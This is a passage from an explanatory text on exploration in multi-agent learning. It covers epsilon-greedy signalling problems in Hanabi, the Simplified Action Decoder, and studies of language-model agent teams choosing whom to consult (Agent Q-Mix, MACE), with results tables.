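With 10 moves, $p = 1/100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the numerator is $0.991 \times 0.01 = 0.00991$. The second term of the denominator, for random moves in the other 99% of cases, is $0.001 \times 0.99 = 0.00099$. The result is 0.91. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the two terms are 0.0091 and 0.0099, and the probability falls to 0.48. Other values of $\varepsilon$, and a more common situation, give:

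| $\varepsilon$ | Situation with prior 1/100 | Situation with prior 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the player still makes its greedy move 91% of the time, but the rare signal is more likely to be a random move than a message. The problem is worse for rarer signals, because random moves make up a larger share of their occurrences. A partner that learns from such data has good reason to ignore the signal, and then the first player gains nothing by sending it.

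Earlier researchers had worked around the problem. One team set $\varepsilon$ to zero after a short initial phase, which keeps random actions from obscuring the signals but ends exploration. The Bayesian Action Decoder instead randomly chooses a whole rule for turning private cards into moves. Every player knows the chosen rule, so they can interpret even exploratory moves. The method has to track the players' common knowledge, which takes a lot of computation and requires knowing the game's rules.

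### Showing partners the greedy action

The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) keeps ordinary ε-greedy exploration but gives the partners an extra input during training. Each player computes its greedy move and then sometimes replaces it with a random one. The partners see the move that is played, and at the next step they also receive the greedy move. The $\varepsilon$ terms then drop out of Bayes' rule, so the probability in the example above is 1 for any $\varepsilon$. After training, $\varepsilon$ is zero, so the move the partners see is the greedy move, and the players need no extra channel to share it.

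Partners need to see both the move a player executed and the move it would have made without exploring. To respond well to a random move, they must know which move was executed, just as the later agents in the ring must respond to the action that agent 1 carried out. They also need the move the player would have made to infer what it knows, because relying on the executed move alone would let random choices corrupt the inference.

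Hu and Foerster first tested this on a small game. Two players each get a private card, and the second sees the first one's action before acting. The players can earn 8 without communicating and 10 if the first player's action reveals its card. Independent Q-learning averaged about 9.5. Adding the greedy action as an extra input raised the average to 9.97 over 100 runs.

In Hanabi they trained recurrent Q-networks in 6,400 parallel games, with exploration rates of at most 0.1. SAD builds on VDN. The table gives the average score over 13 training runs, with the percentage of games won in brackets:

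| Players | Independent Q-learning | VDN | SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.77 (43.9%) | 23.83 (45.0%) | 23.87 (47.9%) |
| 3 | 23.02 (26.2%) | 23.71 (41.2%) | 23.69 (41.1%) |
| 4 | 21.99 (10.2%) | 23.03 (23.6%) | 23.27 (29.4%) |
| 5 | 20.60 (2.3%) | 21.18 (2.3%) | 22.06 (7.2%) |

SAD's gain over VDN is clear only with five players, where it leads by more than three standard errors in both score and win rate. With two and four players it leads by less than two standard errors on either measure, although Hu and Foerster call these gains significant as well. With three players there is no gain, which they do not explain. They also trained the network to predict hidden features of the game, which helped with two players but lowered the scores with three or more.

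Hand-written strategies achieve near-perfect scores with three to five players, far ahead of SAD. Hu and Foerster suggest that SAD does not explore conventions. This makes sense because a new convention helps only if one player starts to send a signal and another starts to read it in the same way. Clean evidence helps the players learn the current convention, but independent random moves rarely test a different one.

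### Random choices for agents that write text

For agents built on large language models, each action is a token (a word or part of a word). Replacing tokens at random is close to useless, because most of the replacements would be errors rather than alternatives. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ per token, a 500-token answer would contain five random tokens on average, and only 0.7% of answers would contain none. Sampling from the model's own probabilities keeps the text coherent, but it often changes the wording more than the approach.

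Random choices are more useful at a higher level, where each option leads to a coherent piece of work. An agent can pick at random which teammate to consult or which role to take, and the language model then writes text that fits the choice. The random choice comes before the reasoning that makes the parts fit together, as it does when a team adds noise to its payoffs before running max-sum.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Q-Mix*, apply this idea with QMIX. A team has two specialists and one reviewer, all running on the same language model. In each round, every agent chooses one of six communication actions:

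- work alone, without sending anything;
- send its output to everyone;
- send a query to one teammate;
- collect the output of all teammates;
- pass its output to the next agent for checking;
- exchange outputs with one teammate in a debate.

The three choices together determine whose output each agent reads in that round. The agents then write their contributions, and after two or three rounds a final step combines them into an answer. The reward is the answer's accuracy minus a small penalty for the number of tokens the team used.

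ε-greedy exploration applies only to the choice among the six actions. The language model writes its text as usual, and training changes only the small networks that choose the actions. $\varepsilon$ falls in a straight line from 1.0 to 0.05 over 50 episodes, and each subject area has only 15 training questions. The entire training run for one area therefore contains 100 to 150 joint choices, fewer than the $6^3 = 216$ possible joint actions for a single round. The team relies on the form of the value to fill the gaps. Jiang and colleagues do not test whether a monotonic value suits the task. Sending one's output to everyone is worth less if the teammates are already collecting it, so an agent's best choice may depend on what the others choose in the same round.

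With GPT-OSS-120B as the language model, the method averaged 72.7% over seven benchmarks, ahead of the best competing system, AutoGen, at 68.6%, and of a single model at 48.7%. The table compares it with the best competitor on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Questions | Agent Q-Mix | Best competitor | Difference in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 400 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0 |
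| HumanEval (coding) | 164 | 97.6% | 96.3% | +2 |
| MMLU-Pro (reasoning) | 70 | 92.9% | 88.6% | +3 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 30 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 30 | 60.0% | 70.0% | −3 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 30 | 53.3% | 43.3% | +3 |
| Beyond-AIME (mathematics) | 100 | 42.0% | 37.0% | +5 |

Each figure is the median of three runs, and most of the gaps between systems are only a few questions. On the first 250 multiple-choice questions of Humanity's Last Exam, with the smaller model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Agent Q-Mix scored 20.8% and the next two systems each scored 19.2%. That is 52 correct answers compared with 48, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

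The savings in tokens are more convincing. On MMLU-Pro, Agent Q-Mix used 112,000 tokens in total, while most of the other multi-agent systems used between 471,000 and 2.7 million. The trained agents mostly worked alone on coding tasks that the model could already solve, and sent their output to everyone on hard mathematics. When Jiang and colleagues made one of the three agents give wrong answers, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 8.6 to 10 points for three of the other systems. But none of their ablations replaces the learned choices with random ones, so some of the gain may come from the prompts and the final combining step.

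### Language-model agents that stop testing their teammates

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking capable agents to explore could replace ε-greedy exploration. They used a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two options with unknown success rates. An agent had to delegate 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to peer A, which answered correctly 60% of the time, or peer B, which answered correctly 50% of the time. Before each choice, the agent saw how often it had asked each peer and how often that peer had been right. The prompt also reminded it that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored.

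Over 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds and chose it nearly every time. In many runs, they settled on the worse peer. A standard algorithm based on confidence bounds kept testing both peers and then mostly chose peer A. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models but still often settled too early.

Suppose, for example, that an agent asks each peer once and then always picks the one with the higher success rate. With probability $0.4 \times 0.5 = 20\%$, A fails its first question and B succeeds. A's success rate then stays at zero while B's stays above zero, so the agent never asks A again.

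Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Choi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B in a variant with success rates of 60% and 40%. In 50% of runs with the ordinary prompt, the model mostly chose the worse peer in the last ten rounds. Adding the formula for the confidence bounds to the prompt reduced this to 23% of runs, and it never happened when a program computed the bounds and the model only had to pick a peer.

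The next experiment used ten agents and questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several texts. Each agent held one of ten passages, only two of which were relevant. In each of five rounds, every agent chose a peer, read its response and revised its own answer. Agents that received the full history and a prompt to balance exploration did worse than agents that chose peers at random. The agents with the history tended to keep choosing the same peer, although the holders of the relevant passages changed from question to question.

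Random choice does well here because of the structure of the task. An agent with an irrelevant passage has nine peers, two of whom hold relevant ones. If it always asks the same peer, it has a 22% chance of reaching one of those two. If it picks a peer at random five times, its chance of reaching at least one of them is $1 - (7/9)^5 = 72\%$. These figures ignore facts that peers pick up from each other. Every random choice is also a sensible question to a real teammate, so it brings in information even when the agent picks the wrong peer.

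Choi and colleagues found more early lock-in when the agents ran on different models. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B rather than another agent in 294 of 297 interactions.

Their remedy, MACE, takes the choice of peer away from the language model. Each agent estimates the reward from asking a peer as a weighted sum of a few features, such as how much the peer's answer differs from its own and how useful the peer has been before. It adds a bonus for uncertainty and picks the peer with the highest total. MACE did better than prompted, random and fixed choices on HotpotQA and on mathematics and science questions. The gains remained when Choi and colleagues froze the learned weights. The weights from HotpotQA also worked on a second test of the same kind.

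MACE learns from rewards that compare each answer with the correct one, so it needs a training phase on questions with known answers. Each agent explores separately, as an independent learner does. This suits a task where any number of agents can ask the same peer, but it would not help two agents discover that they should change their choices together. The results for prompted exploration may soon be outdated, since GPT-5 was the newest model in the bandit test and later models may explore better without help.
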